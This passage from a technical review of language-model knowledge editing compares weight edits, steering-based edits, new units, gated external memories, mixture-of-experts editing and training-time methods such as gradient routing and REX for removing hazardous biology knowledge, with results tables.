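Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector and use it to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit. For each component they compute $g_i$, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering vector. The strength of the edit is

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

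where $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the total amount of editing and how many components it involves. Components with a similarity below $\rho\alpha$ stay exactly as they were. The rest get a rank-one change that writes along the steering vector and reads the inputs on which the component already writes in that direction.

At the same level of general performance, these edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Steering is fairly easy to beat on specificity, because it adds the same vector whatever the input. The edits also target broad behaviours, so it is acceptable, and often desirable, for them to affect many prompts, whereas an edit to one fact about the Louvre needs to be much more selective.

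Another way to choose smaller targets is to use features. Hakimi and colleagues describe PISCES, an editor that changes the weights to remove directions associated with a concept. Deng and colleagues suppressed a module of features for one country with little effect on answers about other countries, which suggests why this approach could help. However, they changed activations rather than weights, and a permanent change to weights could still affect other features that use the same neurons.

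### Installing a fact in a new unit

ROME changes only the second matrix of an MLP block, so it must use the activations that the first matrix already produces. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, put a new association into one spare neuron, setting both what the neuron responds to and what it outputs. The nonlinear function can then keep the neuron nearly inactive on other texts.

Suppose the edited prompt drives the unit with a strength of 6 and another text drives it with a strength of 3. A linear edit would have an overlap ratio of 0.5. If the unit has a threshold of 4, subtracting it leaves 2 and −1. GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, turns these into about 1.95 and −0.16, so the ratio falls to −0.08. The unit's response therefore does not have to be proportional to the similarity between the two inputs, whereas the effect of a change to the down-projection matrix is.

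Oskin tested this in a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The new unit moved the intended word from 578th place to first and raised the model's error on other text by 0.25%. A rank-one edit raised that error 40 times as much, which implies an increase of about 10%, and only brought the word into the top ten. Such an increase is high for one edit, so part of the difference may come from the small model or from how Oskin set up the rank-one edit. Average error on other text is also a broad measure, and this kind of measure did not show the damage to particular words in Hakimi and colleagues' experiment.

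The unit's layer also matters. A vector written before the second layer kept only a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also installed an attention head that marks a chosen token and a unit two layers higher that reads the mark, so the edit acted only in texts where that token had appeared earlier. A similar design might let an edit require both a mention of the Louvre and a question about its location, which would avoid errors like the one about Obama's birthplace.

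Finding a suitable unit requires some idea of what the existing units do. Oskin names a component's output based on the predictions it contributes to, and this works for nearly half of the components in each model. The names predict how much harm deleting a component causes. An editor has less information about what the remaining components do.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

External memories avoid interference inside a matrix. Singh's external memory, INLAY, stores each edit as an entry containing an encoded question and the tokens of its answer. INLAY finds the entry most similar to a new question, and a gate determines whether to use it. If the gate opens, INLAY raises the scores of the answer's tokens one after another. Otherwise, the output is identical to the original model's. Deleting an entry removes the edit completely, which ordinary weight edits don't guarantee.

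The gate has much the same problem as ROME's key, because questions about the Louvre's location and its opening date look alike and the gate may open for both. Singh tested this on RippleEdits with 100 edits. The table gives scores on facts that should change as a consequence of an edit and on facts about the same subject that should not.

| Method | GPT-J, should change | GPT-J, should stay | Qwen2.5-7B, should change | Qwen2.5-7B, should stay |
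|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.6% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| New fact retrieved into the prompt | 45.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| INLAY | 31.3% | 5.1% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| WISE | 47.7% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 32.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0% | 8.2% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| ROME | 16.6% | 6.3% | 16.5% | 10.7% |

INLAY handled the consequences of edits better than ROME and AlphaEdit, but in GPT-J it preserved even fewer of the other facts about the edited subject. Putting the retrieved fact in the prompt gave the best overall result in both models. The model can then use the fact only when it is relevant to the question, whereas INLAY can only output the stored answer.

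A gate can also be too strict. On CounterFact, the memory editor GRACE failed on every edit in all three models where Singh ran it. As a memory fills up, its gate becomes more likely to make the opposite error and apply an edit to an unrelated prompt. With 400 edits stored for GPT-2 XL, INLAY's specificity was 56.7%. It rose to 100% when Singh required the best match to beat the runner-up by a clear margin.

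The benchmarks that Singh examined cannot measure how well a gate rejects irrelevant edits, because none of their questions requires a system to ignore its memory. A router that always chose the best action therefore scored 78.7%, the same as a fixed rule that always used the memory. Singh had earlier trained a router that gained 15.9 points in two of the tests, but comparing it with the fixed rule showed that it had mostly learned to override incorrect gate decisions.

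After Singh removed the relevant edits for half of the questions, the perfect router scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule. Deleting edits is an artificial way to create questions that no edit covers, so the figure does not show how much a good router would help in ordinary use. But it does mean that a high score on the usual benchmarks is not evidence that a router will leave the model's answer unchanged when no edit is relevant.

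Many current models contain routers of their own. According to *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, almost all editors based on a formula like MEMIT's were built for models without experts, although GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 all use them. In such a model, a layer's output for one token is

$$\sum_{j\in S} g_j W_j k_j ,$$

where $S$ is the small set of experts that the router picks, $g_j$ is the weight given to expert $j$, and $W_j$ and $k_j$ are that expert's down-projection matrix and key. A change to one expert has no direct effect on tokens that go to others. This could make edits narrower than in GPT-2, where one matrix serves every token. However, the router picks experts from the vector at the current token, so in a left-to-right model "Louvre" goes to the same experts whatever question follows it.

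### Training a capability into known weights

All these methods start from a model that was not trained to make later edits easier. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead controls where the model learns something, by masking gradients during training so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant and used it to isolate knowledge of biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the model had to learn to do without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

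Switching off the reserved weights during training directly addresses the problem of shared components, because the rest of the model learns not to depend on the part that the developer will remove. At the same level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. Filtering misses biology in articles with other labels, but with this method such passages tend to update the reserved weights anyway. Training needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

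The knowledge was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology text before it matched one that had never lost the subject. The same recovery took 13 million tokens after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. In a separate experiment with bilingual stories, less of the unwanted language leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards.

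Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, extended the idea to large models that have already been trained. Their method, REX, works on models with experts:

1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and adds copies of them to the model.
2. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to the right group.
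3. The developer deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to suppress what remains.

Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then put the experts back, fine-tuned the full model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, and deleted the experts again. Accuracy on the hazardous biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. For a model treated only with RMU, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

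The clean-up step is necessary because some of the knowledge stays in the old experts and in weights used for all text, such as the attention layers. REX therefore reduces the sharing of weights but doesn't eliminate it. Both methods also remove a whole subject at a time. A developer can plan a removable set of weights for hazardous biology, but not a separate set for every fact that might later need correcting.

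### The remedies compared

These approaches were tested at such different scales that their results are not directly comparable. Deleting a subject is also easier than changing one fact, because the model doesn't have to give a particular new answer.

| Approach | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Largest model and number of edits in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit with Wikipedia text | Keys similar to those in encyclopedic text | Facts about the same subject; mathematics and code; spread through later attention | 8 billion weights; 20,000 edits |
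| AlphaEdit with self-generated text | A wider range of keys, including those for mathematics and code | Facts about the same subject; spread through later attention | 8 billion; 20,000 edits |
| Penalty on excess attention | Other subjects in texts that mention the edited one | Most facts about the same subject; keys that overlap | 20 billion; single edits |
| Output vector editing | General text, for a few dozen edits | Other texts that need the suppressed word | 7 billion; 100 accumulated edits |
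| A new unit | Texts on which the unit stays silent | Texts that activate it by mistake | 12-layer model; single associations |
| External memory with a gate | Every answer for which the gate stays closed | Similar questions that open the gate | 8 billion; 2,000 edits |
| Reserved weights from the start of training | Abilities learned with those weights switched off | Knowledge that leaks into other weights | 254 million; one subject removed |
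| REX | General abilities held in the old experts | Knowledge left in the old experts and attention layers | 35 billion; one subject removed at a time |
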